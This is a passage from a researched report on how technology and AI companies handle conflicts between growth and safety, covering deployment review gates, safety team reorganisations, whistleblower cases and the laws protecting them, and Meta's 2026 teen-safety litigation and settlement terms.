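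The case also differed from the conflict of April 2025, when good test results outweighed a few testers' impressions. GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on OpenAI's alignment tests, so OpenAI has yet to show publicly that it would hold back a popular model because of impressions alone. Jackson credits OpenAI for dropping GPT-6.1 Astra but argues that a private company should not be the one to make that decision.

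### When Microsoft went around the gate

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was responsible for reviewing powerful new models for serious risks before public release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Kevin Roose of the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

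OpenAI's directors learned about the missing approval by accident. Keach Hagey writes in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting and mentioned it.

Microsoft's staff may have skipped the review to move faster than Google, or they may have thought that a small trial didn't need one. Either way, the review seems to have depended on product teams submitting their own launches. A company could instead build the rule into its software, so that its servers won't run a new model for the public until the reviewers have recorded their approval. Someone could still bypass this check, but only deliberately, and the system would record it.

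### Facebook's civic integrity team

A dedicated team may lack formal power over launches, but its staff can concentrate on one kind of harm and its leader can argue with other executives. Facebook's civic integrity team worked on elections and political violence. Its head, Samidh Chakrabarti, asked members to put the public's interest ahead of Facebook's, according to a 2021 TIME investigation. For the November 2020 US election, Facebook prepared dozens of emergency measures, such as slowing the spread of posts its software judged likely to incite violence, and used many of them.

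On 2 December, a month after the vote, Facebook broke up the team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Frances Haugen, a former member, told *60 Minutes* that managers acted as if the danger had passed with the election. Guy Rosen replied that Facebook had merged the team into a larger one so that other areas, such as health, could benefit from its methods.

Rosen's reason is plausible, and neither account cites a growth forecast. But the merger left Facebook without a separate team whose leader could argue solely for preventing civic harm, and the company made this change without rejecting any proposals. Haugen also linked the decision to the attack on the US Capitol five weeks later. That link is harder to support because Facebook decided separately when to lift its emergency measures, and the rioters also organised on other services.

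Reorganisations can weaken safety work even when nobody intends it. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 technology workers about putting AI ethics into practice. Many had little authority and depended on persuading product teams, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. Interviewees also found it hard to get ethics prioritised in companies organised around product launches.

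### What the Oversight Board can and can't decide

Meta can't merge its Oversight Board into another department. It pays for the board through a separate trust, which it set up in 2019 with $130 million, and the board chooses its own cases. Meta has agreed to follow the board's rulings on whether a post should stay up, unless doing so would break the law. It doesn't have to follow the board's wider recommendations, but it does have to respond to them in public.

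In 2023, Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to take down a Facebook video in which Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had threatened his opponents with violence. Meta removed the video. The board also recommended suspending his accounts for six months, but Meta declined.

Neither power covers the decisions in which growth most often takes priority over safety. The board rules on posts, but it can't order Meta to change its ranking formula, make teenagers' accounts private or hire more reviewers. In 2021 it reviewed Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump and sent the company 46 questions, including one about how the News Feed had affected the visibility of his posts. Facebook refused to answer that question and some others, saying, among other reasons, that the board did not need some of the information and that legal or privacy concerns protected some of it. Meta has generally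 obeyed the board's rulings on posts, but restoring or removing one post has almost no effect on its business.

### Who should safety staff report to?

A common proposal is to have safety staff report to someone who doesn't run the product. The best evidence for it comes from banks. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that during the financial crisis of 2007–08, shares fell less and return on equity was higher at US banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) found that banks with stronger risk departments before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it. They measured strength partly by the chief risk officer's seniority and pay. But a cautious bank may both give its risk officer more authority and make safer loans, so these studies can't prove that the structure prevented the losses.

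At Wells Fargo, by contrast, the branch-banking division's risk officer reported to the executive who ran the division and its sales programme. Employees under pressure to meet sales targets opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank's independent directors investigated and concluded in 2017 that the decentralised risk structure had limited what the central risk department could do.

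Boeing's experience suggests that a new reporting line is not enough if the same managers still influence staff pay. Some Boeing employees certify the safety of its aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. In a 2016 survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, according to a 2020 congressional report on the two 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Boeing later restructured their unit. In 2024 an expert panel convened by the regulator found that the change had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

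### Auditors who answer to the board

An internal audit department examines whether a company's other controls work and reports to the board of directors instead of management. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that such a department could give directors a more accurate picture of a lab's risks. In the Bing case, an auditor could have compared a list of live tests with the Deployment Safety Board's approvals and reported the gap to OpenAI's directors, who instead learned of it from a chance conversation.

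But Wells Fargo had internal auditors throughout its scandal. In 2025 the US banking regulator fined the bank's former chief auditor $7 million for his failures related to the scandal. Auditors at Meta would face a further problem, because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and can replace the directors they would report to.

### Pay and harm metrics

Companies can stop tying bonuses to growth. Wells Fargo dropped its product sales targets for branch staff in 2016. At technology companies this would remove only part of the incentive to put growth first, since many employees, including safety staff, own shares whose price depends on growth. Owning shares didn't make bank chiefs more careful. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives' incentives were better aligned with shareholders' interests did no better in the financial crisis, and possibly worse.

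Another proposal is to let a harm metric stop a launch. For that to work, the company has to decide in advance what to do about an unclear result. Suppose a harm affects 1 user in 1,000 and the company won't accept a 10% increase. In an A/B test with 100,000 people per group, that increase would mean 110 cases on average instead of 100, a difference the test would detect only about one time in ten. A company that launches unless the test detects harm would therefore release the harmful version about nine times in ten.

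The company could instead launch only if the test rules out a 10% rise. But with groups that small, it would approve a harmless feature only about one time in ten. To approve harmless features 80% of the time, it would need about 1.6 million people in each group, by the formula given earlier. That is possible for ChatGPT or Instagram, but a small company would have to accept a looser limit or rely on expert judgment. Even a large company can miss a harm it doesn't measure, as OpenAI did with sycophancy.

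## What have whistleblowers changed, and what protects them?

Safety staff who are overruled inside a company can take their concerns to a regulator, a legislator or a reporter. Two former Meta employees, Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, did so and helped the lawsuits that later exposed much of Meta's record. Others lost their jobs after raising concerns and have struggled to prove retaliation. American law often offers whistleblowers little protection because it mostly covers reports of lawbreaking, and a company that rejects a safeguard for the sake of growth may not have broken any law.

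### Frances Haugen and the states' investigation

Haugen joined Facebook in 2019 and worked on its civic integrity team. Before leaving in May 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents, including the research on ranking. Her lawyers, from the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid, filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. She also gave documents to Congress and to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing articles about them that September. She testified to senators on 5 October.

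Securities law protects people who report to the SEC, but the SEC does not regulate the safety of teenagers. So Haugen's complaints argued that Facebook had misled investors by hiding what its research showed. No public enforcement case is known to have followed.

Publicity had a quicker effect. Two weeks after the first article, Facebook paused its plan for Instagram Kids, a version for children under 13. Forty-four attorneys general had asked it in May to drop the plan, so the articles were probably not the only cause.

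In November 2021 a bipartisan group of attorneys general announced that they were investigating how Meta promoted Instagram to young people. They cited recent reports about Meta's own research, which is good evidence that Haugen's disclosure helped prompt the investigation. The states sued in October 2023. According to the California Attorney General's office (2026), they defeated Meta's attempt to have the case dismissed in 2024, its request for a decision without a trial in June 2026, and its attempt to halt the case that August. Meta settled the same month, almost five years after the first article about its research.

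Haugen showed investigators that Meta had been studying these harms for years, and investigators can't easily demand a study without knowing that it exists. Her documents were only part of the evidence. The emails about private accounts, for example, became public through a lawsuit.

Facebook replied that Haugen had worked there for less than two years, had no direct reports and had never attended a decision-making meeting with top executives. That is a fair reason to doubt her account of what those executives were thinking, but it doesn't weaken the documents as evidence, because other people wrote them.

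Haugen had also limited Facebook's power to punish her by resigning first. Antigone Davis, the company's head of safety, told senators that it would not retaliate against the whistleblower for coming to the Senate, but she did not mention giving documents to a newspaper. Haugen later told the New York Times that she could support herself because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right time. An employee with a mortgage and a work visa would have risked much more.

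### Arturo Béjar's warning

On the day Haugen testified, Béjar emailed Zuckerberg and other executives. He had worked on safety at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team, partly because of how people had treated his teenage daughter on the app. An Instagram survey had found that about 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. Béjar argued that Meta was missing most of this harm because it measured only content that broke its rules. Two years later, he told senators that Zuckerberg never replied.

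Béjar has since become a key witness for the plaintiffs in trials in New Mexico, Los Angeles and Tennessee, according to MLex's *Meta asks US judge to block Bejar testimony* (2026). Meta lost the first two, although those juries also heard much other evidence.

In August 2026 he testified for the states in Oakland. He said reviews and pay for staff on user-facing products depended mostly on how many people used those products and for how long, and that "in that context, safety was an afterthought" (Ortutay, 2026, *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies*). He also said that his research had found "tens of thousands" of children under 13 on Instagram, and that Meta had no targets for checking the ages of users suspected of being children.

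Meta tried to stop Bejar from testifying. It told the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, that he had sent self-deleting messages on Signal despite court orders to preserve them, according to Swift (2026), in *Meta moves to block 'star' witness Bejar testimony*. MLex reports that the messages went to state attorneys general, while Daily Journal's *Meta seeks to bar whistleblower from social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that they went to former Meta employees. Gonzalez Rogers called the request a "'Hail Mary' attempt to eliminate a strong witness", according to Ruwitch (2026), in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*.

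Daily Journal's *Whistleblower can testify at social media addiction trial despite deleted Signal messages* (2026) reports that she nevertheless said the deletions could lead to an adverse-inference instruction. This instruction tells jurors they may assume the missing messages would have helped the other side. If the messages were relevant, deleting them was a serious mistake for a witness whose value depends on jurors trusting him.

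Meta's lawyer cross-examined Béjar about his former colleagues and asked whether he had solved any of the risks he worked on. Béjar answered that the teams were full of qualified people and that none of the risks had been solved, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). His answer supports Meta's argument that the problems are hard, but it does not explain why Meta chose weaker settings than its staff had recommended.

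Béjar's evidence is strongest on what he saw before leaving in 2021, such as the survey and how Meta assessed its staff, and weaker on the company's later motives. He called optional tools such as Instagram's "quiet mode" "designed to fail". Few people do turn on optional tools, but a poor design doesn't prove that Meta wanted them to fail. The settlement ended the trial before the jury could decide whether to believe him.

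### People who say they lost their jobs for speaking up

Twitter dismissed Peiter Zatko, its head of security, in January 2022. That July he filed complaints with the SEC, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. He alleged that far too many employees had access to sensitive systems, in breach of an earlier FTC order. He also alleged that executives could earn bonuses of up to $10 million for raising the number of daily users but nothing specifically for removing spam accounts. Twitter said it had dismissed him for poor performance and called his account a false narrative.

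None of the three agencies is known to have published a finding that settled who was right. Shortly before Zatko complained, Twitter agreed to pay him about $7 million over lost compensation, the Wall Street Journal reported. The agreement restricted what he could say publicly but allowed him to speak to Congress and government agencies.

Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, has had less success. He says he found that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data and that hackers were taking over about 100,000 accounts a day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*. His 2025 lawsuit alleges that Meta rejected his fixes because it put user growth first, and fired him after he told Zuckerberg he had gone to the SEC. Meta says it fired him for poor performance and that his claims are distorted.

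A judge dismissed former WhatsApp security head Baig's retaliation suit against Meta in March 2026 but allowed him to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026). Kim (2026), in *Meta Ends WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit For Now*, explains that his reports did not qualify for protection because they did not relate to internal accounting controls. The court did not decide whether WhatsApp was insecure. Baig has since filed a fourth version of his complaint. Meta argues that it still does not show that the managers responsible knew about his protected reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*. No ruling on that version is known.

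In May 2025, Meta researchers Joshua DeFriez and William Sevedge and four former employees told Congress that Meta had suppressed research into the dangers its products, including virtual-reality headsets, posed to children. DeFriez and Sevedge tried to stay anonymous. Meta dismissed DeFriez in January 2026 and Sevedge in May 2026. Their lawyers call the dismissals retaliation in a letter published by US senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee (Grassley (2026)).

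The lawyers say that both men had excellent reviews and that each was the only person on his team to lose his job at the time. They also say Meta could have identified DeFriez because a newspaper had quoted a message sent to him personally. But Meta's explanation that it was reorganising is plausible, because Bloomberg reported that it was cutting more than 1,000 jobs in its virtual-reality division the week it dismissed DeFriez. The lawyers have shown how Meta could have identified the men, but not that the people who dismissed them had done so. Grassley asked Meta to respond by 5 August.

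In the most recent of these lawsuits, Devin Kim, an engineer who helped train Grok, sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court in June 2026. He alleges that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present findings on AI safety to its leaders. His complaint mainly blames Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who has since left, and says that Ba put rapid development ahead of safeguards, according to Mullick (2026), in *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns*. The companies had not responded publicly when the article appeared, and no ruling is known. Kim now runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks he says he raised, which gives him a reason to press the case but doesn't show that his account is wrong.

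### Why the law leaves a gap

In the United States, protection depends heavily on which law an employee thinks the company has broken. The main federal statutes for private companies cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct. New York is an exception, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The table compares the laws most relevant to social media companies and AI labs.

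| Law | Who it covers | What they can report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sarbanes-Oxley Act** (US) | Staff of publicly traded companies and their contractors | Suspected shareholder fraud, some other frauds, or breaches of SEC rules | Reinstatement, back pay and compensation |
| **Dodd-Frank Act** (US) | People who report to the SEC in writing | Possible breaches of securities law | Reinstatement and double back pay; a separate award of 10–30% if the SEC collects penalties above $1 million |
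| **SB 53** (California) | Staff at frontier AI developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A lawsuit, a court order to stop the retaliation, and legal fees |
| **EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act** | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | Breaches of the AI Act | Protection from retaliation and compensation under national law |
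| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** (US, proposed) | Employees; a June 2026 version adds contractors | Breaches of federal law on AI, security lapses, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |

Suppose an Instagram researcher had gone to a government agency in 2020 because Meta refused to make teenagers' accounts private. The refusal was not in itself securities fraud, so Sarbanes-Oxley would have protected her only if she reasonably believed that Meta was also deceiving its shareholders or breaking another rule the Act covers. If she had gone only to a newspaper, neither of the two securities laws would normally have protected her.

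SB 53, in force since January 2026, is aimed at much larger disasters. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an OpenAI tester had reported the flattering version of ChatGPT under this law, harm spread across hundreds of separate conversations would probably not have counted as a single incident, however many people it affected. The tester might not have qualified for protection anyway, since the Model Behavior team was responsible for tone rather than catastrophic risks.

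Within its narrow scope, SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The company must then show, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. This rule would help someone whose employer blames a reorganisation. But the law took effect after xAI dismissed Devin Kim, so he is relying on older California labour law.

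The EU directive protects more kinds of people, and it has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. If a worker suffers after making a report, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Workers can also report conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without clearly breaking it. The AI Act bans some manipulative systems that cause significant harm, so the directive might protect a worker who reports a chatbot that exploits lonely users. But most frontier labs are American, and an engineer in San Francisco may find it hard to enforce European protections against her employer.

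The proposed federal law would come closest to filling the gap. It would protect an employee who warned of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal employees have had protection on these terms for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. The tester who warned about ChatGPT would have a better chance of protection under this standard, but would still need to identify a specific danger, and a feeling that the model was "off" would probably not be enough.

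The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* was introduced and sent to committee on 15 May 2025 and had not advanced by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month its sponsors proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. It is not yet known whether the protections have become law.

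Another bill could help people in Baig's position. He said Meta had breached an FTC order, but the FTC has no comprehensive programme to protect or reward whistleblowers. In October 2026 three members of Congress introduced the FTC Whistleblower Act, which would do both, according to Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). It would cover reports of violations of consumer protection and antitrust law, which might well include lying to parents about safety but might not include openly choosing a riskier design.

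### Agreements that kept former staff quiet

A company can also discourage criticism through the contracts it asks departing employees to sign. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked them to promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and had not known about it.

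OpenAI's reversal was one of the fastest in these cases, and the company gave up little by making it. It says it had never taken anyone's shares under the clause. But the threat alone could have kept people silent, and nobody can count any warnings they withheld.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them. It later promised that no such clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns publicly.

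Meta still relies on a non-disparagement clause against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. She sued in June 2026 to overturn an order that stops her from discussing the book. The clause exposes her to a claim of $50,000 per alleged breach, according to The News International's *Former Meta employees sues company, says it is trying to silence her* (2026). Meta has called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations. If the accusations are false, Meta could answer them publicly or sue for defamation, in which case a court would decide whether they were true. Even a true statement can breach a non-disparagement clause.

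### Do the labs' internal channels work?

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024. It offers staff an anonymous hotline, prohibits retaliation and says they may report to government agencies. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of the seven companies it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. When a policy is public, outsiders can check whether it covers lawful but dangerous conduct and whether contractors can use it, and former staff can say whether the company followed it.

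SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously. Developers must send the person who made the report monthly updates and inform their officers and directors at least once a quarter. OpenAI's directors might have learned about the missed Bing review sooner through such a channel. But the law does not require a company to publish its reporting policy or act on the reports it receives.

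There is little public evidence of how often staff use these channels or what happens when they do. In April 2025, Grassley asked Meta how many requests it had received from employees who wanted to disclose information to federal authorities and Congress. Fifteen months later, he said the company had not fully answered his letter. The known cases are mostly failures, because employees whose managers fix the problem have no reason to take it to Congress.

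Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told staff in 2025 that leaks were more likely to make the company resist change than to make it change. Meta did change after at least one leak, removing its rule on "sensual" chats with children after Reuters asked about it. But if Bosworth is right about less embarrassing leaks, Meta has even more reason to show employees that its internal channels get results.

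California will provide some of the missing figures. From 2027, its attorney general must publish anonymised annual totals of the reports received and reviewed under SB 53. These totals will exclude reports that stayed inside a company and complaints about the more common harms that SB 53 does not cover.

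## What have lawsuits forced companies to change?

In 2026 Meta lost two jury trials, and a judge also ruled against it, over harm to young people. In August it agreed to pay 47 states up to about $17 billion and to limit how long teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook. Two laws had long made such cases hard to win in the United States. Section 230, passed in 1996, generally stops people from suing a platform over what its users post. The First Amendment protects speech, and companies argue that this protection covers their choice of what to show people.

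### Suing over design and deception

Suppose a girl develops an eating disorder after months of watching extreme diet videos on Instagram. If her parents sue Meta for carrying the videos, Section 230 will probably block the suit, because other people made the videos. They have a better chance if they sue over something Meta itself did, such as offering her a filter that imitates cosmetic surgery, or telling parents that the app was safe when its own research suggested otherwise.

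The 29 states that sued Meta in federal court in October 2023 used both arguments and offered evidence of more than a hundred allegedly deceptive statements. In 2021, for example, Adam Mosseri told Congress, "I don't believe the research suggests that our products are addictive." Meta called this an opinion protected by the First Amendment. In her June 2026 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers answered that the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. She left it to a jury to decide whether Meta had made such statements to reassure its customers. Meta also claimed immunity for its statements to Congress under the constitutional right to petition the government. She rejected that too, citing evidence that Meta had publicised the same statements elsewhere.

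Section 230 limited the states' claims about design more severely. In 2024 Gonzalez Rogers ruled that those claims could cover only filters that alter a person's appearance, tools for limiting time in the app, and Instagram's option to run several accounts. That excluded infinite scrolling and the ranking of the feed. The states claimed that Meta offered the time-limit tools mainly for show. One internal document suggested that tools such as Take a Break had "served as proof points" but did little to change how people behaved.

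State courts have allowed broader claims. Massachusetts's highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 does not bar the state's design claims against Meta, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). In New Mexico, a judge held Meta responsible for endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that Meta will appeal that ruling, and that Meta and Google said they would appeal a verdict in Los Angeles. An appeals court could overturn either the New Mexico ruling or the Los Angeles verdict by reading Section 230 more broadly. Because the two cases are in different states, only the US Supreme Court could settle the question nationally.

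### Two verdicts and a nuisance ruling

| Result in 2026 | Legal basis | Sum | Changes to the apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New Mexico jury, 24 March** | Unfair or deceptive trade practices | $375 million | None |
| **Los Angeles jury, 25 March** | Negligence and failure to warn | $6 million from Meta and YouTube together | None |
| **New Mexico judge, 6 August** | Public nuisance | $567 million | A 90-hour monthly limit for under-18s, among other safeguards |
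| **Settlement with 47 states, 26 August** | Alleged breaches of state consumer laws and a federal child privacy law | $12.2 billion to $17.2 billion over ten years | Time limits, age checks and other defaults for teenagers |

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act 75,000 times. The maximum penalty was $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total (Koch, 2026, *New Mexico seeks massive penalty from Meta*). The state then asked Judge Bryan Biedscheid to rule that Meta had also created a public nuisance, an old legal term for conduct that harms a whole community.

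Biedscheid agreed after a three-week trial without a jury. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that he likened Meta's platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. He wrote that the platforms were a nuisance because "their purpose and effect is to optimize engagement", even in ways that damage teenagers' health (*Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*, MediaPost, 2026). He found that the design had contributed to higher rates of depression, eating disorders and self-harm. Meta said the claims against it misrepresent the facts, and the court's finding may not survive the appeal.

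The $567 million pays for repairs, much as a polluter might pay to clean up a river, according to IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*. It is not compensation for past injuries, which New Mexico law generally does not allow in such a case. About three-quarters of the money will fund mental health treatment. The state had asked for $953 million and for some remedies that Biedscheid refused to order. His limit of 90 hours a month averages three hours a day, which would still allow fairly heavy use.

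In Los Angeles, a young woman known as Kaley sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, and the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Both companies can easily afford their share of the $6 million award. But the case was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers estimate what similar claims are worth, and a thousand such awards would total $6 billion.

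### What Meta agreed to in Oakland

The states' federal trial opened in Oakland on 18 August, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. It ended eight days later, before Mark Zuckerberg could testify. Meta settled with those four states, 43 others, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, so some reports give totals of 48 states and $18 billion. Only New Mexico and Florida stayed out.

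Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled that it did not follow the notice and consent rules in the federal law on collecting data from children under 13, but a jury would have had to decide whether that law applied. The agreement is a consent judgment, which means that the parties negotiated it but a court can enforce it. Its main terms for users aged 13 to 17 are:

- Teenagers get two hours a day across Instagram and Facebook combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent agrees to change this. The apps also interrupt them after 60 and 90 minutes.
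- Meta mutes most notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days and from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. every night.
- Like counts are hidden unless a parent agrees to show them, and filters that imitate cosmetic surgery are blocked.
- Teenagers can choose a chronological feed of accounts they follow, and Meta has to remind them of this every 90 days.
- Within a year, Meta's age checks may mistake no more than 3% of users aged 13 to 15 for adults, and no more than 10% of those aged 16 or 17. The targets are looser if Meta builds its own system.
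- An independent auditor, whom Meta pays, checks whether it is keeping to the terms.

Meta must decide on 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours and must not mislead the public about its safety features, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026).

Several of these terms reverse decisions described earlier. When Meta let users choose to hide likes, fewer than 1% did, so hiding them by default should affect far more people. Other terms mainly stop Meta from withdrawing protections it already had. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) describes private accounts for teenagers and the ban on surgery filters as existing policies.

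Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count toward the two-hour limit. A teenager who has spent two hours on Reels can still watch a 25-minute video. PPC Land points out that this gives Meta a reason to promote longer videos. Teenagers whose parents approve every request may also notice little change.

The settlement does not restrict infinite scrolling, and teenagers still get the personalised feed unless they or their parents choose otherwise. Meetali Jain, who runs the advocacy group Tech Justice Law, said the settlement relies too much on parents instead of changing designs meant to keep children on the platforms (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Arturo Béjar said the deal "allows Meta to define harm" (Ortutay and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*). Gonzalez Rogers's ruling on Section 230 may help explain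 these omissions, since the states could not have argued at trial that the feed itself was unfair. But the states won some terms outside those three kinds of feature, including the chronological option.

### Approval and the first deadlines

Gonzalez Rogers received the agreement at 6 a.m. on 26 August and approved it that day. She asked how the limits would work for teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them, but said she would not prolong the litigation "for a tweak", according to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026).

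The agreement required Meta to make its first annual payment by 26 September and gave Meta and the states until 26 October to choose an auditor, but it doesn't show whether either happened on time. The chronological feed and the interruptions are due in late December. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the daily limit and the night block, and until August 2027 to meet the first targets for its age checks. It is too early to know whether the changes help teenagers.

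Most of Meta's obligations last ten years, but PPC Land reports that the daily limit and night block last only five unless its rivals adopt similar rules. If they do, Meta must cut the limit to one hour per app and extend the block to run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Daily Journal describes these stricter limits as starting automatically after five years, but the California Attorney General, like PPC Land, says they depend on other platforms.

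A legislature would have struggled to impose some of these terms. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *Getting to 'yes' on safe social media for teens* that a court blocked a Virginia law setting a one-hour daily limit, and a federal appeals court struck down a California rule on like counts. Meta could waive its own free-speech objections by settling. Some critics object that the states used a lawsuit to get what the Constitution would bar them from passing as law. It is hard to see Meta as a victim, since it had experienced lawyers and chose to sign. The objection is stronger for teenagers, who lose access to lawful speech and had no part in the negotiations.

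### The money that depends on YouTube and TikTok

About 30% of the money, or $5 billion, is not guaranteed. Meta says it will release this part only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour limit, a nighttime block and age checks, and each pay a matching amount. The agreement requires Snap to adopt the restrictions too, according to PPC Land. If a state never meets the conditions, Meta keeps that state's share.

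Meta argues, as in the earlier example of two rival apps, that a company that keeps a safeguard alone loses users, because teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". It has agreed to pay $5 billion more and accept tighter limits if its competitors accept similar ones. Either Meta thinks equal rules are worth that much, or it doubts that it will have to pay. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the conditions would be met, since YouTube, TikTok and Snap were not parties to the case.

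The clause does give the states a financial reason to pursue those companies. Pennsylvania sued TikTok and Snap in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, suggests that Google and TikTok might rather pay than spend years in litigation. But each would have to pay about $5.3 billion on Meta's terms, and a company that expects to win in court has little reason to do that.

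Meta's support for common rules has limits. In November 2025, Meta and Google each sued to overturn California's age restrictions on social media. Meta may sincerely believe that the law violates free speech and still accept similar limits voluntarily, but it also had more control over the terms of a settlement than over those of a law.

Florida's absence could help test Meta's claim about teenagers switching apps. From February, teenagers in Georgia should face the two-hour limit, while those in Florida need not. Meta's argument will look stronger if teenagers in Georgia then spend much more time on TikTok and those in Florida don't, but it will look like an excuse if teenagers in Georgia sleep more instead.

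### Is the price high enough to deter Meta?

Each guaranteed annual payment is $1.17 billion. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*), so each payment equals 0.6% of a year's revenue, or about two days' worth. If Meta also had to pay the conditional part, the figure would rise to 0.8%. Paying in instalments makes the deal cheaper, because at 5% interest Meta could cover all ten guaranteed payments with about $9.7 billion today.

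Comparing a fine with a company's total revenue is crude, because a fine deters the company only if it exceeds what the company gained by taking the risk. By the earlier estimate, a safeguard that cut the number of ads Meta shows by 1% would cost it about $2.2 billion a year, nearly twice the guaranteed payment. Deterrence also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose a company saves $6 billion over six years by rejecting a safeguard, then faces a 50% chance of a $10 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $5 billion, so rejecting the safeguard still looks profitable. Shareholders also bear the fine, often years later, when the manager who rejected the safeguard may already have collected a bonus for raising engagement.

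The Oakland jury saw a sign that somebody at Meta had thought this way. On 25 August the states questioned Francesco Fogu, a design director at Instagram, about a 2023 presentation on how to respond to government regulation. One slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Fogu co-wrote the presentation but said he did not remember writing the slide. Daily Journal does not report which rules the slide referred to or whether anyone followed the advice, so the slide is not evidence of a particular decision.

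State attorneys general and Meta settled the next morning. They wrote in their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026) that they had been negotiating for more than two years, so the slide did not cause the settlement.

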